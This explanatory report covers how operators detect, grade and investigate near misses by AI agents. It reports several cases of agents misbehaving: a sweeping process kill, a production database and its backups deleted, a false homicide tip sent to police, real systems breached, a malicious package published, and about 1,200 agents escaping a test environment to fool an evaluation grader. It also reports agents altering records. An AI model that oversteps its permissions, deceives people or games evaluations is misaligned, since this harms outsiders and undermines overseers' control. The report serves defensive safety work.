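# Revising safety rules for AI agents after near misses, and preparing for failures not yet seen

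## What agent safety rules are and what counts as a near miss

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or logs into accounts, then reads the result and makes the next call. The people who deploy agents set limits on these actions. Occasionally an agent runs up against a limit, or reaches a situation where nobody thought to set one, and no harm follows. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recounts that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have formal systems for collecting such close calls together with accidents, on the theory that both expose the same weaknesses. Operators of AI agents are starting to do the same, but they do not yet agree on terms.

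A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, the harness, passes it the tools, carries out the calls that it writes and records them. Anyone who evaluates an agent is therefore evaluating the harness and the model together, a point that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes about performance and that holds for safety too: the same model can be harmless in one harness and dangerous in another. (Usage varies. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* stretches "harness" to cover the instructions as well.)

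A trace, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the record of one session. It contains, in order, the instructions, the model's reasoning if the operator keeps it, the tool calls, their results and any human interventions. A trace can be misleading about what happened in the world. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its session by saying it has booked a flight, when the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

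### Where a safety rule can live

A safety rule is any stated limit on what an agent may do, and the mechanism that carries it out is a safeguard. For example, an operator or developer could put the rule "do not destroy other people's work" in any of seven places.

1. Training. The developer writes a guide to how the model should behave and trains the model towards it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a case where this layer wore thin: the company's models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so it trained them for that ability specifically.
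2. The prompt. The operator writes the rule into the instructions that the model reads when it starts work.
3. Permission rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, users sort tool calls into those to allow, those to ask about and those to deny. The harness checks the deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and the first match settles the matter, so a narrow allow rule cannot cut an exception out of a broad denial.
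4. Runtime checks. A program inspects each call just before it runs. It may be a short script or a second model: in one mode of Claude Code, Anthropic has a classifier review actions in the user's place and block those it judges unsafe.
5. Monitors. A monitor, often another model, can read the whole trace as it grows and so catch a sequence whose single steps all look acceptable. The one that OpenAI built can pause a session and alert the user, who resumes the work if the alarm was false.
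6. Sandboxes and credentials. A sandbox closes off the files and networks that a command can reach. Credentials settle which accounts and services will accept the agent.
7. Human procedures. People decide who approves the start of a run, who reads the alerts and who may pause everything, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it suspended its own staff's access to a long-running model.

The first two only shape what an agent attempts. Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and that no wording in the prompt changes what the software will allow. Permission rules match the text of a command, so a rule covers the form in which the agent usually writes the command but may miss others. Anthropic warns users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary around the program. A sandbox works at the level of the operating system, which applies the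 sandbox's limits to a command and to every process it starts, whatever the command does, according to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code. The same guidance notes that this sandbox does not govern the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which only the permission rules cover.

Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce permission systems to what the agent can access and when it must ask. That is a good way to configure one, but a sandbox has no information about purpose. The permissions an agent needs to compare suppliers' offers may also let it place an order that nobody wanted. Rules about purpose have to be applied through training, the prompt, a monitor or people, where enforcement is least certain.

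### Hazard, near miss, incident

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a deletion tool that runs without confirmation. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because a safeguard, a person or chance prevented it. An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm or crossed a boundary that its operator or a third party had set.

Published definitions differ from these. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, reserve "incident" for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights or damage to property. They call anything that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard, including near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. They define a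 hazard as a flaw in the system, which becomes a situation when it is exposed to the outside world. An incident follows, as either a near miss or a harm event. They add that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025 and do not claim that theirs is ready for use.

A workable test for whether a blocked action counts as a near miss is whether harm would have been a plausible result without the safeguard. A block that only stopped the agent from listing a folder it had no need to see would not count. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, who write about cybersecurity, use "near miss" to mean an attack stopped just in time. They sort such cases by whether a human or a system intervened and whether the intervention was active or passive. A refused command could also be seen as the system working normally, and an operator who logged every refusal as a near miss would soon have a log that nobody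 reads. Operators can apply the test only if they keep a record of refused calls.

The definitions differ more sharply over boundary crossings that cause no harm. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions in the real world. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece that retells the case, cautions against reading those numbers as a failure rate for ordinary products, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. On Perset and Aranda's definitions the episode is a hazard, unless one counts the pressure on the maintainer as a harm. Wei and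 Heim would call it a near miss, which they treat as a kind of incident. It is also an incident on the definition given above, since the agents went past a limit that their operators had set. That seems the better answer, because the boundary was a safeguard that failed. Grouping the case with those in which the boundary held would hide that failure, which is what an engineer most needs to know about.

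Sources differ on whether to include failures caused by attackers. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* includes an example in which testers used an email to make Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent reveal sensitive user information. Wei and Heim exclude security incidents of this type. The voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 also exclude them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, those practices cover only actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. An executive at a security vendor, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls that exclusion a blind spot. He has a commercial interest in the issue, but the complaint is fair. One of the three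 agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), may eventually cover both kinds of failure. Its slides distinguish attacks on AI from harm caused by AI, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a similar two-part revision of its incident guidance.

Excluding attacks from near misses does more harm than good for people who have to repair safeguards, because a credential that gives too much access allows the same damage whether the agent misuses it unprompted or on a stranger's instructions. Both kinds of event belong in one record, with a field for the cause because the investigations will differ. Investigators will examine the channel through which the instructions arrived after an attack, and the agent's task, training and permissions after unprompted misuse.

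### The stuck processes

One small event shows how much these choices matter. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI built new safeguards and tested them by running the model again in a small set of reconstructed environments where it had earlier misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

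One of the misses went as follows. The agent had many search processes that were stuck, and every command it issued hung. It then issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, by a signal that gives a program no chance to save its work. The command timed out and did not execute. OpenAI lists the event among its "low-severity incidents", although nothing happened. (A replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour, as OpenAI notes, so the model need not have issued this command the first time round.)

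This was a near miss under the definitions above. The agent was allowed to kill those processes, so it crossed no permission boundary. The new safeguards did not catch the command, but a timeout stopped it. Every command on the machine was hanging, which had prompted the agent to issue this one and quite possibly made it time out too.

Reviewers can rate an event by what happened or by what could have happened. What happened is a matter of fact, whereas a reviewer with some imagination can see a possible catastrophe in almost any event, and the ratings then no longer help anyone decide what to fix first. But a rating by outcome can make an event look minor when only luck prevented serious harm. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent working for the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a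 routine task and responded by deleting the whole production database and its backups. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. In both this event and the earlier one, an obstacle in routine work led to a sweeping and destructive remedy that the permissions allowed. Rated by outcome, they sit at opposite ends of the scale, so an operator who reads only the top of the list would miss the chance to learn the same lesson from the earlier event.

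The agent's permissions limit the guesswork because they cap what it could have done. If the machine held only the agent's own stuck searches, killing everything was a crude restart and "low" is right on either view. But "low" is wrong if a colleague's job had been running there for three days. OpenAI does not describe what else was running or explain its rating. Perset and Aranda offer a precedent for rating by potential, since they define a "serious" hazard by the harm it could plausibly lead to. A sensible record would rate both the actual result and the worst result the permissions allowed, and note what prevented the worst result.

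### The arithmetic of near misses

Suppose L events a year reach the last safeguard, which fails on each with probability q. The operator should then expect Lq harms and L(1 − q) near misses a year. If L is 40 and q is 5%, that is 2 harms and 38 near misses, so someone who studies only the harms learns from 2 of the 40 events.

Changes are also easier to notice sooner in near misses than in harms, because near misses are more common. If a new model doubles L to 80, near misses rise from 38 to 76, which is hard to miss. Harms rise from 2 to 4, but an operator whose L had stayed at 40 would see four or more harms in about one year out of seven by chance. Near misses can also fall when safety gets worse. If L stays at 40 but the last safeguard weakens, so that q rises from 5% to 10%, harms double to 4 while near misses fall from 38 to 36. The raw number of near misses is therefore a poor safety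 score.

This calculation relies on assumptions that may not hold for agents. One is that whatever gets past the last safeguard does harm, and another is that the operator sees every near miss. An operator who sees only half of them, 19 alongside the 2 harms, will estimate q at 2 in 21, almost twice its true value. A third assumption is that events are independent, but OpenAI describes a model that kept trying where earlier ones gave up. If a safeguard fails 5% of the time, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 40%, and an agent that learns from its failures will do better. The near misses must also resemble the harms. If a monitor stops clumsy attempts but misses subtle ones, the 38 near misses are a poor guide to the 2 harms. Where chance prevented the harm, as with the timeout, nobody can estimate q at all.

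Revising safety rules is a cycle, and the case of the stuck processes illustrates one round of it. Someone has to detect the command in the trace, even though the safeguards missed it and nothing broke. They then explain why the agent chose such a sweeping remedy, decide which of the seven places to change, and write a rule that also covers other sweeping commands. They test the rule in replay and against ordinary work that it might obstruct. They also have to anticipate failures that no trace has yet shown, limit the damage an agent could do if every rule falls short, and share the case with others who run similar agents, whose own reports become the starting point for the next round.

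## Detecting and recording near misses

Late on 18 July 2026, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The agent had seen nobody, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. A spam filter caught the message before any investigator read it.

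Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent the form, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. These dates come from the police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, and TechRadar also gives the 72-day figure. The company ended the automated test and added a validation step. It has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026).

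The agent had been making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. They "did not rule out form submissions", as Anthropic puts it in a passage that The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes. The agent therefore crossed no boundary that its operator had written down, and the event counts as a near miss. (One could argue that a police tip line carries an implied ban on false tips, which would make it an incident.)

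### Where the signals come from

Blocked calls are the easiest signal to collect, because the harness can log each one along with the rule that blocked it. But this log only covers actions that someone thought to forbid. The police tip and the command that would have killed every process on OpenAI's machine were both allowed, so neither would have appeared in it.

Users, who know what the task was for, also reject or undo actions that the rules allow. Most rejections are unrelated to safety and happen because the user wanted different code. Users who face many requests tend to approve them without reading them, and an unattended agent has no user to reject its actions. If someone restores a deleted file from a backup the next morning, they do so outside the harness, where no log links the repair to the agent.

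A monitor can read sessions that nobody watched. *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one for the coding agents used by OpenAI's own staff. One of the company's strongest models reads each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. It looks for actions that conflict with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules, and grades them by severity. OpenAI reported that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, it raised about a thousand moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level.

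That is fewer than one moderate alert in ten thousand sessions. The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised such a case. The delay also matters more than it seems, because it starts at the end of the session. If an agent works for three days, the monitor may not read its first mistake until three days after it happened.

Evaluation transcripts contain many near misses because testers deliberately put agents into difficult situations, but someone has to review the transcripts to find them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring of internal agents had largely left out evaluations. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

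The consequences of this gap became clear in July 2026, when Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems, the earliest from April. The search took two days, but the company had stored the evidence for months without looking for anything of this kind. Even then, Anthropic missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August.

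Staff notice things that no monitor is set up to detect, such as an agent that finished a job suspiciously fast. But they report only what they happen to see, and only if they know where to report it. A participant in a NIST workshop on monitoring asked where to report model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security vulnerabilities, and called the answer "unclear still".

Complaints from outsiders are the weakest of these sources. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions. Outsiders who notice something may not realise that an agent was behind it. The Philadelphia agent left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the police had no one to contact with a complaint.

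The logs kept by the systems an agent acts on are the best check on all other evidence. After meeting Anthropic, the police found the tip in the website's records and the matching email in the spam folder, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*. Such logs show that a form arrived or an account logged in, but rarely why. Japan's AI Safety Institute observes in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) that many AI incidents are first detected as ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and are traced to an AI system only when the cause is analysed. An operator should therefore ask its security team to check whether one of the company's own agents held the credential used in any odd login or deletion.

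An operator can test these sources by picking one harmful action that the rules currently allow and asking which source would reveal it. If only a complaint from outside would, the operator should expect to wait months to learn of it.

### What a usable record contains

A signal tells someone to look. Whether they can then work out what happened depends on what the operator kept.

| Field | What an investigator needs it for |
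|---|---|
| Model and exact version | To tell whether the fault follows one model or appears in several |
| Full instructions, including the operator's prompt | To see whether a rule existed and whether its wording covered the action |
| Tool calls and results, in order and with times | To establish what the agent did and what it could have known at each step |
| Permissions, credentials and network access in force | To work out the worst that the agent could have done |
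| Attempted actions that the harness refused | To see whether the agent stopped at a limit or kept trying |
| Human approvals, with what the person saw | To separate a bad action from a bad approval |
| What stopped the event, and the actual result | To tell a safeguard that worked from luck |

Anthropic's three July incidents show why a near-miss record should include the model version. One model recognised that it had reached production systems and continued its attack. Another suspected that it had, but went back to believing that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that the tasks differed and that this was not a controlled comparison, but without the version field an investigator could not have asked whether newer models behave differently.

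The permissions field has to be filled in from the systems themselves, not the prompt. According to the prompt in all three cases, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew this. A permissions field copied from the prompt would have wrongly listed no internet access, leaving out the fact that explained the rest of each case.

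Running the agent again is no substitute for a missing trace, since a replay may never reach the situation that mattered.

Organisations also need to keep records for longer than it takes to detect an event and notify everyone it affected. The security executive who complained about the federal practices in TechRadar says organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days. On that schedule, a police department would have had nine days left before its logs were deleted when Anthropic called, and an organisation affected by the January incident would have had no logs left to examine. The evidence from 2026 suggests that keeping logs for a year would be safer.

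### Keeping the log away from the agent

An agent that can write to its own log can damage it by accident, for example by deleting old logs when somebody asks it to free up disk space. It may also do so deliberately. Anthropic's alignment researchers have collected case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. So the harness should immediately send each entry to storage for which the agent has no credentials. The account that writes entries should be able to add to the log but not edit or delete existing entries.

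The TechRadar article suggests going further and treating the agent's account of itself as a claim, with the receiving system's log as the evidence. One of the July incidents supports this approach. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry as part of its exercise. Early in the run, it had reasoned correctly that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. A reviewer who relied on the agent's reasoning would have wrongly concluded that nothing outside the simulation was affected, even if the agent had reported its beliefs honestly.

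The reasoning is still worth keeping because it is often the only evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Anthropic says the model in the Philadelphia transcript seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though further analysis may change this view. The website's records could not have shown what the model intended, only that the tip existed.

### What NIST found missing

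Much of the work of detecting and recording near misses lacks an agreed method. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report known as AI 800-4, drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. The participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report collects their views and does not measure how common each problem is, but several of the gaps it describes apply directly to near misses.

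Participants said that there was little guidance on reporting incidents or flaws, and that it was often unclear what to do once someone had spotted an anomaly. Each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, and participants thought that the current effort depends too heavily on news coverage, which near misses rarely get.

Near misses are also hard to detect because no one sees everything an agent does. A company that builds on someone else's model sees what its own application does, and the model's developer sees what the model does, but neither has the whole trace. When employees use agents through personal accounts, their employer has no record. Identifiers that would tie an action to a particular agent are not yet standard. The three federal agencies' later practices list the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor. A TechRadar article objects that this list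 omits the identity layer, meaning the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

Privacy is a reason to share less detail about near misses. Rao and colleagues cite research on the risk that a third party could identify the user from the timestamps and activity details in an incident report, even without a name. Logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share. An operator can restrict access to the full trace and circulate a shorter account, but that account may leave out details that other operators need.

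The report also names the difficulty of scaling human review as use of a system grows. Arithmetic shows how severe that difficulty is.

### Most alerts are false

Suppose an operator runs a million agent sessions, of which 100 contain a real near miss. Its monitor catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That sounds like an excellent monitor. It flags 90 real near misses and about 1,000 harmless sessions, so the reviewers receive roughly 1,090 alerts, of which 8% are real. In general, if a share π of sessions contains a near miss, the monitor catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

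P(real | alert) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

When only 1 in 10,000 cases is a near miss (π = 0.0001), the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. Raising the detection rate, s, from 90% to 100% would catch ten more near misses per million cases, but still only 9% of alerts would be real. Cutting f from 0.1% to 0.01%, with s at 90%, would raise that share to 47%.

A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is plausible. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports circumvention of restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is a single model output and a session may contain hundreds, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

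At 15 minutes each, 1,090 alerts take about 270 hours to read, or three hours for each real near miss found. The monitor becomes far more useful once reviewers sort its alerts by type of session. Suppose a tenth of the sessions had credentials for live systems, and these contained 80 of the 100 near misses. In that group, the monitor raises about 172 alerts, of which 72 (42%) are real. In the other 900,000 sessions, it raises about 918, of which 18 (2%) are real.

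An alert is worth reading when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm that reading it could avert, exceeds the cost of reading it. That harm must exceed about 2.4 times the cost for sessions with live credentials, and 51 times for other sessions. Reviewers should therefore start with alerts from sessions whose permissions allowed irreversible damage or damage to outsiders. A second model can screen the rest, and people can read the alerts it passes on.

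Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) outlines the company's widest search. A first pass checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording does not rule out less severe events, and Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip 19 days after publishing it.

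If a second model screens the alerts and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, people read about 131 alerts instead of 1,090, and 62% of them are real. But the screening also drops nine near misses, in addition to the ten that the monitor never flagged. These figures assume that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If both overlook the same subtle behaviour, the second model removes false alarms but recovers none of the near misses that the first one missed.

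It is hard to find out what the monitor misses. The ten near misses it failed to flag lie among almost 999,000 unflagged sessions, so a random sample of a thousand has about a 1% chance of containing even one. Planting known cases in the ordinary traffic gives a better estimate, as does checking how many near misses reported independently by staff were also flagged by the monitor. If the monitor had flagged 18 of 20 such cases, that would suggest a catch rate of 90%. However, staff and the monitor probably both catch the blatant cases, which would make the estimate too high.

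Human reviewers can also dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic used automated monitors to check its training environments for tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives. This kept the flawed environments in training longer. The mistake is understandable, because a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread in the example above would be right 92% of the time. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Asking reviewers to write down why an alert is false would also help prevent wrong dismissals, and would give colleagues a stated reason to check.

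### Why people discount near misses

Even if a near miss gets past all these obstacles, people may not be convinced that they need to act. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, examined how organisations learn from events too rare to provide statistics. Near misses give organisations more cases to learn from, but they are ambiguous. When a pilot avoids a collision, the airline can reasonably conclude either that its flights are in danger or, more comfortably, that its pilots are good at avoiding collisions.

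In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people judge a near miss as a success or a failure. Students, NASA employees and contractors read about a project manager's decisions on an unmanned space mission. Only the ending varied: the mission succeeded, failed, or ran into a problem and came through by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

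In further experiments from the same work, participants made decisions about a Mars rover that might have to drive through a dust storm. Those who learned of earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who did not, and they felt that the risk was lower.

It can be rational to lower the risk estimate somewhat after a near miss. Suppose someone thinks a hazard is equally likely to have a 10% or a 40% chance of causing harm, which averages to 25%. After one harmless encounter, their estimate should fall to 22%. If they already knew the true chance, their estimate should not change. The lesson also depends on what prevented the harm. The Philadelphia tip ended in a spam folder, which is some evidence that the filter works but no evidence of how often the agent invents testimony.

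Anthropic and the police disagreed about how serious that event was. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes it and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact" and as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. The police replied that their own safeguards had limited the impact and did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a witness to a homicide. Anthropic is right about the result, but a revision of the rules ought to consider how serious the act was apart from the safeguards that limited its impact.

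The remedy is to grade each event twice, as with the stuck processes, once for the worst possible result and once for the actual one. Experimental evidence supports this. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen then took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Showing reviewers the trace only up to the point where something stopped the agent can push them towards the second view. They grade the worst possible result from there, and only then learn how the event ended and grade the actual result.

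In the Philadelphia case the second grade would be "none". The first depends on whether the reviewer grades only this tip or everything the agent was permitted to do. The tip could at worst have wasted investigators' time and given a family false hope, since the police treat any tip as a lead to assess. But the same permission covered any form on any page the test happened to select. Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, none of which the department processed, according to Stan, citing the New York Times. The tip alone would get a low to moderate grade, but an agent free to submit forms to strangers would get a considerably higher one, which is the grade to use when deciding what to fix.

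## Finding out why a near miss happened

A severity grade determines which near miss to deal with first, but a new rule has to address a cause. A near miss can almost always be explained by saying that the model misbehaved or that the operator made a mistake. Both explanations are often true, but a rule based on either one is poor because it addresses only one of several causes. An operator who blames the model will forbid what the agent did, but whatever led the agent to do it will still be there for the next agent. If the operator blames the mistake instead, they will correct the faulty setting but learn nothing about how the agent behaves when some other setting is wrong.

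### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sets out a framework for tracing an incident back to its earlier causes. It borrows from aviation, where investigators sort causes into four levels, from the organisation down to the unsafe act, and proposes three kinds of contributing factor for agents.

System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the data and feedback used in training, the training methods, the system prompt and the software around the model. A fault in one of these can produce a class of events, and even the developer may struggle to find it. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

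Contextual factors are features of the particular situation, namely the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. For example, two instructions may conflict, or a tool may give the agent more access than the task needs.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain. An agent can fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose the wrong action, or carry out a sound choice incorrectly. For example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, or write its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available. These labels describe visible faults in behaviour and don't imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

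The categories overlap. For example, a badly specified reward is part of the system but also encodes the task. Under the framework, a cause should go in whichever category best suggests a remedy.

Investigators need different evidence for each kind of factor. For system factors, they need the system prompt, logs from the harness's components and a record of changes between model versions. For contextual factors, they need the user's prompt, any outside text the agent read, and details of each tool, including its state before and after the agent used it. They can detect cognitive errors only from what the agent wrote and did.

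The framework's main example is EchoLeak, a flaw that let a hostile email extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public information reveals one factor of each kind. The software around the model didn't filter out the email's hidden instructions or detect the confidential data being sent out. The email was in an inbox the agent could read. And the agent either mistook the hidden instructions for its user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

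Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the agent failed to identify whose instructions it was reading, or identified the source and complied anyway. The repair depends on which happened. In the first case, the harness could label each piece of text with its source. In the second, labels would add little, and the developer would have to change the training or block the outgoing data whatever the agent does.

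The framework leaves out the top of the aviation scheme, so none of its three kinds covers supervision, as when an on-call engineer sees an alert and lets the run continue. Investigators should add a heading for supervision, because it played a large part in the biggest case of 2026.

The stuck processes described earlier can illustrate the method, though the causes given here are only possibilities. System factors might include training that rewarded the model for never giving up, or a harness that lets searches pile up without limit. The context was a machine on which every command hung, perhaps with no tool for stopping only the agent's own searches. The agent may have made an error of decision, if it chose the broadest remedy without weighing narrower ones, or of observation, if it could not see what else was running.

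Each candidate cause supports a different rule. A cap on simultaneous searches might have prevented the jam, and a tool that stops only the processes an agent has started would have given the agent a way to clear it. A rule that the agent must first list what a command will affect would have failed here, because the listing command would have hung too.

### Testing an explanation

A suspected cause becomes credible when changing it changes the agent's behaviour. The basic test is to rebuild the situation and rerun the agent many times, since the same model does not always act the same way. If an agent does something dangerous in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that the behaviour won't appear in 20 reruns. It takes 299 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After n runs without the behaviour, an investigator can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about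 3/n.

Once the behaviour recurs at a measurable rate, the investigator can change one condition, hold the others fixed and compare the results. For the stuck processes, the investigator could recreate the same jam with and without the narrower tool. Suppose the tool cut sweeping kills from 30% of runs to 10%. About 60 runs with it and 60 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 3% to 1%, the same proportional improvement, would take about 770 runs with the tool and 770 without.

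Changing one condition at a time can mislead an investigator when either of two conditions is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing only one makes no difference, so the investigator wrongly rules out both. With two suspected conditions, it is better to test all four combinations: both present, each present alone, and neither present.

Investigators can also repeat the test and change only the model version. If an older version behaves well, the cause is likely something the developer changed between the two versions. This comparison works only if the tasks are the same and someone can still run the older model.

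### The Hugging Face attack

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations that it had paused. Over the next six days, agents that it had meant to isolate from one another got out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR, which evaluates AI models, published the outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI without payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published.

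About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised on a shared internal service. About 700 of them joined the attack.

In the ExploitGym evaluation, an agent must build a working attack from one specified weakness in a program. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a grader would inspect their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They went into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool this grader, according to METR, though OpenAI's setup had no such check.

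METR had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as also wanting to help their peers. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. METR did not have time to check the labels closely. OpenAI instead emphasizes that agents looked to cheat by finding solutions online. On METR's reading, hiding the solutions better would have done little to prevent the attack, because many agents already had their answers. An accurate description of the scoring would have removed their main reason for the attack, but it would also have given them an easy way to cheat.

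The agents went to such lengths partly because many tasks could not be done as intended. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% are impossible by the intended route. No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), which is consistent with that estimate if some correct answers came by an unintended route. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. Because OpenAI set those budgets, this finding is closer to an experimental result than the one about difficulty.

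OpenAI ran one direct comparison after the event. It found that using the harness and system prompt from its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task by more than 99%. This preliminary result is the best evidence in either report that a particular change would help. But OpenAI changed the harness and prompt together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

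The comparison between models is weaker. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody can turn those shares into rates without knowing how many agents were launched on each. METR could not test the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. Securing such a model this way is sensible, but it prevents the reruns that could explain what the model did. Operators should arrange supervised access for investigators in advance.

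#### The part played by training

OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to what it had rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found the original, copied it and earned a reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems beyond their task increasingly often. They sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, became much more common. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training with an official collaboration tool.

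This account is plausible and fits the timing, but the rate could also have risen simply because the model was becoming more capable. Training a copy without the flawed tasks and comparing the two models would test the account directly, but it would be expensive. No outsider has checked the account, because training was outside the scope of METR's investigation. According to The Decoder, METR's questions for a full inquiry include whether investigators can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether the planned remedies would address the root causes. METR acknowledges that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

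#### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had already tried a fix based on a narrow diagnosis. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. They blocked the flaw responsible and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents reached the internet by another route. The fix addressed a real cause, but agents with impossible tasks still had good reason to look for another flaw.

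Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that people had also seen the behaviour and let it continue. In late May an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Training the model better would not fix these failures, because they are not faults in the model.

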